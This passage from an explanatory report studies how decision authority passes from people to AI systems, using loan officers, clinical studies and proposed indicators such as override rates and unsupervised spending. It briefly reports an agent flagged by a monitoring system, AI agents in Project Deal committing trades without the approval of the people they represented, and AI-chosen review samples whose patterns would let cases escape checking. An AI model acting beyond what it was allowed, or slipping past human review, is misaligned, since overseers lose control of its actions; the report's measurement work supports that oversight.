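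Severe risks were rare. Distorted beliefs, the most common, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In 0.018% of conversations, there was evidence that a person had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages the AI drafted and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

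In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The study doesn't identify the cause, and the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users also rated the conversations with these risks more favorably than average, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect the problem would probably miss it.

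We can learn little from this about whether a loan officer still decides loans. The study covered consumer accounts and screened out purely technical exchanges. If a bank's own software displays a recommendation and the officer clicks "approve", there is no conversation to classify. A transcript also can't show who was entitled to overrule the advice, or what happened to the loan.

*Who's in Charge?* also defines disempowerment differently, based on whether people see the world accurately and act on their own values, and it holds that deference isn't disempowering in itself. An officer who is content to approve accurate recommendations without reading them might not count as disempowered, even though the AI has real authority over her decisions. The applicant, who has the most to lose, isn't in the conversation. So we can't infer from the low rates, or from their rise over time, whether people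 are losing authority at work.

### The cost of switching the system off

A transfer of authority is lasting only if people can't undo it. Whether they can depends on whether the firm could bear the consequences of switching the system off, whether anyone left could do the work, and whether those affected have a say. A firm could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The earlier bank model gives a rough idea of the cost. Without AI, the officer has to investigate every application fully. This brings the bank 1 and costs 0.5, so the payoff is 0.5. The table compares this with the bank's payoff when the AI is running. In the last row, the officer has lost some of her skill, so checking takes her twice as much effort.

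| | Payoff with AI | Payoff without AI | Share lost by switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled officer, weaker AI | 0.58 | 0.50 | 14% |
| Skilled officer, stronger AI | 0.79 | 0.50 | 37% |
| Less skilled officer, stronger AI | 0.77 | 0.25 | 68% |

The bank loses more by giving up a better system, but that isn't a reason to prefer a worse one. The officer's loss of skill, shown in the last row, is more troubling. It has almost no effect on the bank's results while the system runs, because she rarely checks anyway, but it halves what the bank can achieve without the system. A manager who watched only current results would have little reason to spend money on keeping her skills up.

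Competition makes it harder to suspend an AI system for long. In a book covered by MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* (2026), Paul Cheek argues that companies lose ground when they keep people involved in decisions that AI can make more efficiently. If he is right, a bank could withstand suspending its system for a week, but not for a year, while its rivals kept theirs. A regulator that suspended these systems at every bank would remove that disadvantage, though customers would still get slower decisions.

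### Whether anyone left could do the work

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from a colonoscopy study that Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

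Before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The centres didn't randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain part of the fall. If AI did cause it, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise growths they had looked for thousands of times. More likely, they became used to a prompt and looked less carefully without one. A lapse of attention might be much quicker to reverse than a lost skill, but the study didn't test whether detection recovered.

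In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed a slower change among cancer specialists. They spent a year studying a five-site hospital system that had begun using AI to draft radiation treatment plans. Their 42 participants included 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists and 7 dosimetrists, who design the plans. They conducted 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked.

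The system was a success by the usual measures. Planning became 15% faster, the dose measures improved and clinicians felt more confident. But after a few months, some reported that their intuition was "rusting" and that they approved plans too quickly. One said, "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway." That is a fair description of real authority passing to an adviser while the clinicians' formal role stayed the same.

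Ehsan and colleagues responded by adding a display of who else had changed a plan, when and why, which helped clinicians think more critically about the AI's suggestions. Participants reported a loss of skill, but the study didn't measure how well clinicians planned without AI before and after the year. Such a test would be difficult because several different plans can be valid for the same patient. The colonoscopy study did measure performance, but it doesn't show what the doctors noticed or thought.

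People can lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The example works because travellers can usually tell whether they have arrived. A doctor who misses a growth gets no such signal, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Skill matters most for control when it is the only way to tell that the system has gone wrong.

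A firm can also lose the ability to do the work without AI even if no one's skills decline. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies, reports few layoffs but less hiring. Suppose a bank has 100 officers who learned to judge loans without AI, 8% of them leave each year, and their replacements all learn with AI. Then 66 of the original officers would remain after five years and 43 after ten. The bank's headcount and task lists could stay the same throughout.

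Some firms are moving faster and cutting the people whose job is to check. Fortune (2026) reports on a company that laid off what an executive called "measurers", in middle management, finance, legal and internal auditing, and kept "builders", such as engineers. He said the aim was to change the kind of work the company does, and it had a record number of vacancies. The company may well run better, but auditors and lawyers are among the people best placed to notice that a system should be switched off. A firm that has let them go would need to hire some before it could judge whether to switch a system off.

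### Whether the people affected have a say

An owner who can switch a system off can take back authority, but workers and customers may still have none. In the OECD survey, almost two thirds of firms that used algorithmic management consulted workers or their representatives about it. That figure is probably somewhat high because managers reported it, and consulting workers doesn't give them the power to block the system's use.

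Workers do seem to have some influence over whether firms adopt the tools. In every country, cost was the main reason firms did not use them. The second was staff resistance in the European countries and Japan, and a lack of skills in the United States. Legal rights may partly explain this. In Germany, for example, an elected works council has to agree before an employer can introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance.

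Customers have weaker protection. European data protection law lets people contest certain decisions made solely by automated means, but it may be unclear whether a decision still qualifies if a loan officer clicks to confirm it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court considered who actually made the decision, not just who signed it, much as Aghion and Tirole did. But an applicant still has to find out that the score was decisive, and a right to human review offers little protection if the reviewer defers to the same system.

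### The owner's right to revoke

Sceptics reply that owners keep the legal right to take any decision back. A bank, for example, can cancel its AI contract. Some firms have already changed course, including the payments company Klarna. It had promoted its chatbot as doing the work of hundreds of customer service agents, but in 2025 it began recruiting people for that work again after concerns about quality. If firms can reverse themselves when AI performs poorly, gradual disempowerment looks more like a series of choices than a process they cannot escape.

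The argument is strong against the claim that a transfer to AI can't be undone in principle. It is weaker against the three tests, because a legal right to cancel doesn't lower the cost of cancelling or supply people who can do the work. Klarna could return to human agents fairly easily because many people can learn customer service in a few weeks. A hospital that needed radiation oncologists could not find them as easily, because the United States has only about 5,000 and training takes years.

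The owners have the right to revoke the AI system's authority, but the officer and the applicant don't. They had no such right before AI either, when head office could impose any lending rule it liked. So moving decisions from an officer to an AI system that the owners understand and could replace mostly shifts power between people. It becomes human disempowerment when the owners, too, can no longer tell what the system is doing well or badly, or can't afford to act on what they know.

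Evidence from actual suspensions would help decide the point. If the Polish doctors' detection rate returned to 28% after a few weeks without AI, the sceptics would have a good case that people can recover such skills quickly and easily. If it stayed near 22% for a year, using the right to switch the system off would seriously harm patients. Firms could test their own staff by running without AI for a planned period and recording what it costs, how many mistakes people make and how fast they improve. Judging the applicant's position requires knowing how often an objection leads to a new decision by someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

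## How decision authority could be measured directly

A bank's records show which loans its AI system handled, but rarely what loan officers would have decided without it. Direct measures of decision authority have to supply that information. Researchers have proposed several such measures since 2025, mostly for AI companies. Economists have measured delegation between people for much longer.

### Proposals so far

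Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount of money that AI spends unsupervised. They also suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They don't define these indicators, and defining them is most of the difficulty. A decision could count as "major" because it commits more than 1% of a firm's revenue or because nobody can reverse it. If an officer approves every AI recommendation without reading it, AI "primarily" makes her decisions, but counting them correctly would require finding out that she doesn't read the recommendations. AI's share of GDP would measure production more than control. If AI chose the site and design of every new factory and people built them, AI's share of GDP could still be small.

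*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) is more specific, proposing 14 metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI. The metric closest to decision authority is a questionnaire that staff fill in after high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run. Staff report whether AI generated the options people chose from, supplied analysis, drafted the documents, made recommendations that people adopted largely unchanged, or raised a risk that changed the decision. They also rate how crucial AI was and describe how they oversaw it. The item about options is useful because AI can gain authority by setting the options, as *Behavioural feasible set* describes, and a count of overrides misses this. Chan and colleagues warn that staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

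Several of their other metrics track changes that may accompany a transfer of authority. Companies would record how researchers divide their time between doing the work and directing or reviewing AI. They would also record how often AI's output has defects at each level of human review, and which actions AI may take without approval. The easiest metric to calculate is

capital share = (computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100.

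If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on everything else, its capital share is 60%. If computing prices halve and it buys the same amount, the share falls to 43%, although no decisions have moved from AI back to people. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that price changes can distort this metric.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) focuses on two kinds of decision at AI companies: which research to pursue, and whether to approve steps whose consequences would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. It proposes that companies report how much computing power AI agents may use for experiments at their own discretion, which decisions are reserved for people, and any reserved decisions that an AI system made anyway. Companies would also plant deliberately flawed AI proposals and report what share of them people reject.

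One proposal would keep the 0-to-5 automation levels but have companies flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. The overall share is 26% whether AI leads two or three tasks in every line, or every task in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. In the second case, two lines of research run with nobody directing the individual steps.

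For ordinary occupations, the nearest thing to a measure of authority is the Human Agency Scale, which Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, applied to O\*NET tasks. The scale has five levels:

| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None; AI handles the whole task |
| H2 | Gives minimal input |
| H3 | Works with AI as an equal partner |
| H4 | Gives input that AI needs to complete the task |
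| H5 | Stays involved throughout, because AI can't function otherwise |

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations said what level of human involvement they wanted in tasks they do, and 52 AI experts judged what level was feasible. The two groups agreed on 26.9% of the 844 tasks. On 47.5%, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

The survey shows that researchers can ask workers about their role task by task. But its question, "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed", doesn't measure whose view prevails when the two disagree. In an equal partnership (H3), either partner could settle every disagreement. A loan officer who must sign every loan could reasonably answer H2, because signing takes only a click, or H4, because no loan is valid without her signature.

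The experts' ratings of feasible levels were also noisy. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *TACT* (2026), a procedure for analysing qualitative data with AI, uses a higher baseline of 0.7 for exploratory studies.

### How economists measure delegation

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), measured delegation at almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in 12 countries. They asked plant managers how much they could invest without authorisation from head office. They also asked where the firm effectively made decisions about hiring permanent workers, introducing products, and sales and marketing. Interviewers scored each of these three areas from 1, if head office made every decision, to 5, if the plant manager had complete real authority.

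If a manager said that a decision was his but needed head office's sign-off, the interviewer asked how often head office gave it. An answer of "So far it has never been refused" scored 4, and approval in about 80% of cases scored 3. The survey therefore treated sign-off as close to a formality when head office had always given it.

Researchers could adapt the investment question to AI by asking how large a loan the system can grant without a person's approval, and how often the person refuses. *From Automation to Augmentation* suggests related questions, such as whether front-line workers can act on AI's recommendations themselves or whether the output goes to a supervisor, and whether the firm has a procedure for disagreements between people and AI.

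The follow-up question works less well for AI. Bloom and colleagues interviewed the subordinate, who knows how often he gets his way. With AI, the boss would have to answer, and she may overstate her own part or misjudge it. Refusal rates also can't distinguish deference from agreement for either an AI or a plant manager. But a bank can resolve the ambiguity for AI by hiding, delaying or randomly varying the system's recommendations, which would be hard to do with a colleague's advice.

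The survey also indicates how precise such interviews are. At 72 firms, a second interviewer questioned a manager at another plant, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.51. If the mismatch were all noise, the correlation would rise to about 0.68 between averages of two interviews each, and to about 0.81 between averages of four. Interviews took 48 minutes on average, so repeating them to improve precision is practical for a sample of firms.

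Measures of this kind seem to capture real differences in how firms work. *Turbulence and Decentralization in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2016) reports preliminary results that firms that had given plant managers more power before the Great Recession outperformed centralised firms in the hardest-hit sectors.

### Six indicators for AI

Any count of decisions depends on what counts as a decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats the rights to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign and escalate as separate rights that different parties may hold. A bank could simply count one decision for each application it grants or refuses, so its files would determine the total.

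A small set of indicators could cover both formal and real authority. In the table, s is the stake in a decision, and a is 1 if AI settled it and 0 if a person did.

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of decisions, weighted by stakes | Σ(s × a) ÷ Σs | Decision records | Low |
| Overrides as a share of disagreements | Overrides ÷ cases where the officer's first verdict differs from AI's | Verdicts that officers record before seeing AI's, in a random sample | Moderate, mostly officers' time |
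| Effect of a randomised lean | Share choosing A when AI favours A − share choosing A when AI favours B | Cases with two acceptable answers | Moderate, mostly design and legal review |
| Cases seen before action | Cases a person examines before the action takes effect ÷ all cases | Time-stamped system logs | Low |
| Largest sum AI may commit alone | Highest amount that needs no prior approval | System permissions and payment records | Very low |
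| Performance without AI | Accuracy without AI now ÷ accuracy without AI before adoption | Planned periods without AI | High |

### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two lending offices each sample 200 applications at random. For each one, the officer records a verdict, then sees the AI's verdict and makes the final decision.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled cases | 200 | 200 |
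| Officer's first verdict differs from AI's | 40 | 10 |
| Officer overrides AI | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides as a share of all cases | 5% | 5% |
| Overrides as a share of disagreements | 25% | 100% |
| Cases where the officer gives way to AI | 30 (15%) | 0 |

A log of final decisions would show only the 5%, so the offices would look identical. Officers in office B usually agree with the AI, and when they disagree, their decision always stands. Officers in office A give way in three out of four disagreements. The 95% confidence interval for the share of disagreements in which officers get their way runs from about 13% to 41% for A and from 69% to 100% for B, so the samples are large enough to tell the offices apart.

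Giving way to the AI can be the right choice. If the AI was right in all 30 cases where office A's officers gave way and wrong in the 10 where they overrode it, they used its advice perfectly.

Planting flawed recommendations would show whether officers defer to the AI only when it is right. Pistillo and colleagues cite precedents in other fields: the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the evaluator already knows. They report that no AI company has published such a test of the people who review what its monitoring systems flag. They also warn that these tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

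The bank should count rejections of sound recommendations too, since an officer who rejects 90% of both kinds may simply distrust the system.

Some decisions are numbers, such as an interest rate, so an officer can give way partially. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the final decision as a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and a reference recommendation, with the organisation choosing the weight. If the officer's first figure serves as the reference, we can rearrange the formula to find the weight she gave the AI:

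weight on AI = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (AI's figure − first figure).

An officer who would have charged 6%, sees a recommendation of 8% and settles on 7.5% has given the AI a weight of 0.75.

Officers could easily game a measure based on disagreements. One who wants to look independent can override the AI in trivial cases, and one who wants to avoid questions can guess the AI's verdict and record it as her own. The AI may also have influenced an officer's first verdict if it wrote the summary she read or the list of terms she chose from. Officers therefore need the original file and a blank field for their answer.

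### Weighting decisions by stakes

Suppose AI decides on 180 loans of $10,000 each and people decide on 20 loans of $200,000 each. AI has made the decision for 90% of the borrowers but controlled only 31% of the bank's lending, or $1.8 million of $5.8 million.

Weighting by money also prevents the bank from gaming the measure by splitting loans. If it recorded each large loan as 20 loans of $10,000, the number of human decisions would rise from 20 to 400. AI's share of decisions would fall from 90% to 31%, but its share of the money would not change. For refused applications, the stake should be the amount requested, because they would otherwise have a weight of zero.

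The amount of money lent reflects the bank's stake better than the borrower's. Suppose each small loan equals 40% of the borrower's annual income, and each large loan goes to a business and equals 10% of its annual revenue. Weighted by those percentages, AI's share is 97%. A regulator who wanted to protect borrowers would learn more from that figure than from the 31%.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists other characteristics that could affect the weight, including how severe a failure would be, how reversible the result is and how easy it is to check. For example, a bank could double the weight of irreversible decisions. But the choice of multiplier is a judgement, and a firm that sets its own weights may choose flattering ones. Publishing the unweighted share alongside the weighted one would make such a choice easier to detect.

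The calculation depends on an accurate record of who decided each loan. All 20 large loans count as human decisions because people signed them. If AI determined half of those outcomes, AI's share of the money would be 66%. A stakes-weighted share can therefore be badly misleading unless the bank tests whether its officers' sign-off is more than a formality.

### Randomised leans

Randomising which terms the AI recommends, as in the coin-flip trial, directly tests its influence on loan decisions where two sets of terms are equally acceptable. With 100 cases for each recommendation, the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish strong influence from weak, but not to track small monthly changes.

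The result depends heavily on which choices the bank tests. Officers may not care whether a loan runs for 58 months or 60, so most might accept either suggestion. The effect would be large, but the bank would learn little from it about important decisions. A bank that wanted a small effect could test choices where officers already have firm habits.

Some of the effect may come from pre-selected options rather than from AI. In an experiment covered by PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, people kept a pre-selected option about 88% of the time. If the bank's software ticks the recommended box in advance, officers may leave it ticked regardless of who made the recommendation. The bank could estimate this part by ticking a random box in some cases without showing any recommendation, and then subtract it.

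### What people see and what AI may spend

The share of cases that a person examines before action is taken is easy to calculate from logs. But a log shows only that an officer opened a file, and she may not have read it. A minimum viewing time wouldn't help much, because she could leave the file open while doing something else.

Reviews after the action should count separately. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the whole delay between an AI's action and the remedy. This delay could grow quickly in a crisis. At Anthropic's reported rate of about 50 transcripts a week, human reviewers would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flagged transcripts,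 though they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

If the bank checks only a sample of cases, it shouldn't let the AI choose the sample. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested AI models told to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. Across 2,304 answers, four models picked 78 requests, and every pick followed a pattern in the request's number or identifier, such as a number divisible by 100. When requests had no identifier, the models picked none in 384 answers. Anyone who discovered such a pattern could keep a case out of the sample. An ordinary random-number generator avoids this problem.

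The largest sum AI may commit alone measures formal authority. A bank can look it up in minutes, but a limit for each loan can hide the total. A system with a limit of $10,000 that grants 500 loans a day can commit $5 million daily. The bank should therefore also report

unsupervised spending = the sum of all commitments that no person approved beforehand.

This makes the second indicator of Kulveit and colleagues something an accountant could calculate. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experimental marketplace, AI agents struck every deal without asking the people they represented for approval. In one of the four runs, people actually exchanged the goods according to their agents' deals, so all the trade in that run would count as unsupervised.

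Written limits may also differ from practice. Chan and colleagues note that staff might grant exceptions easily or approve requests without real scrutiny. The bank could compare its written limit with the largest loan it actually paid out without approval. A measure of unsupervised spending would still leave out loans that officers approved without reading them.

### Performance without AI

The last indicator is the ratio of people's current performance without AI to their performance before the firm adopted it. In the Polish colonoscopy study, this ratio is about 0.79. Many firms never measured their staff's performance before adoption, so they can only divide current performance without AI by current performance with it. This second ratio falls whenever the AI improves, even if staff lose no skill. If officers are right 80% of the time alone and 90% with AI, the ratio is 0.89. If a better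 system raises their accuracy with AI to 95%, the ratio drops to 0.84.

A bank could avoid suspending its system by testing officers on old applications, but it knows the outcomes only for loans it granted. The bank could inflate the score by announcing the test in advance, assigning its best officers or choosing easy files. Officers might also inflate it by consulting a chatbot on their own phones.

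A firm could randomly assign new staff to train with or without AI, then test both groups without it. Anthropic ran a randomised trial with software developers to see whether using AI at work prevents people from building skills.

### The cost of asking for a first verdict

Recording first verdicts takes time and could change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. The time is manageable if the bank uses a sample. At 15 minutes each, 200 verdicts take 50 hours, which is 1.6% of the monthly time of 20 officers who each work 160 hours a month. *TACT* takes a similar approach in research, where people analyse a sample of the data themselves before they review and approve the AI's list of themes.

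The effect on behaviour is harder to avoid. An officer who has to write down a verdict may read the file more carefully than usual, or defend her verdict because she has committed to it. Either would make officers look more independent than they are in ordinary work. The commitment effect is probably limited, since most analysts in the coin-flip trial who had stated a preference still switched when the agent disagreed.

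The bank can check for both effects by comparing final decisions in sampled and unsampled cases. If officers override the AI in 5% of sampled cases but 2% of the rest, recording a verdict has changed their behaviour. The bank should then treat the sample as evidence of what officers can do when prompted to think first, and assume they have less authority in ordinary cases.

It could also avoid recording first verdicts altogether. In one random group of 200 cases, the system would reach a verdict but keep it hidden, and the officer would decide alone. In another 200, she would see the verdict as usual. Office A's officers would agree with the hidden verdicts about 80% of the time and with the visible ones about 95% of the time, so showing the verdict changes roughly 15% of outcomes. In office B, agreement would be about 95% in both groups. The share of disagreements that officers win is then

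(1 − agreement when visible) ÷ (1 − agreement when hidden).

This gives 5 ÷ 20 = 25% for office A and 5 ÷ 5 = 100% for office B, the same as before.

The method assumes that seeing the AI's verdict never pushes an officer towards the opposite one. It is also less precise, because it compares different applications. With 200 cases in each group, office A's 15 points would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and office B's 100% would be very uncertain. But the bank could also use the cases where the AI's verdict is hidden to measure how well officers perform without AI.

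### What exists now and what a survey could add

No statistical office appears to publish any of the six indicators. The closest existing data on AI's share of decisions come from Anthropic, which has attributed planning and execution decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions but has not weighted them by stakes. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations, but people can delegate a task and still make the decisions themselves. The effect of a randomised lean is known for the coin-flip trial but not for ordinary workplaces.

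A manager could report spending limits in a survey, but reliable figures for the rest of the six would require firms' internal data. Chan and colleagues rate information about AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it can reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals.

Self-reported figures would also need outside checks, which companies can restrict. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR's assessment of Anthropic was supposed to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but this check was dropped partway through. Mandatory reporting may come first for AI companies. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring them to report something similar to automation levels.

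A survey that already goes through a worker's tasks could approximate the share of disagreements in which the worker overrides the AI by adding one question: "The last time your own judgement on this task differed from the AI's, whose answer did your organisation act on?" The answers would be "mine", "the AI's", "someone else's", "we have never differed" and "I don't form a judgement before seeing the AI's". Asking about the last occasion spares people from estimating an average. The last option would identify workers who no longer form their own view, provided they recognise this and admit it.

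People may misremember or overstate their influence, so researchers should ask the same question in offices that also record first verdicts. If officers who win 25% of disagreements say they win 70%, researchers would know roughly how far to discount the national figures. The survey would also count people instead of decisions, so an officer who handles ten loans a month would have as much weight as one who handles 300.

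Major corporate decisions would remain the hardest to measure because each firm makes so few. If a company's directors disagreed with AI four times in a year and overrode it twice, the 95% confidence interval for their override share would run from about 7% to 93%. Researchers would therefore have to pool answers from hundreds of firms. A short questionnaire like the one Chan and colleagues propose is probably the most practical way to collect them.
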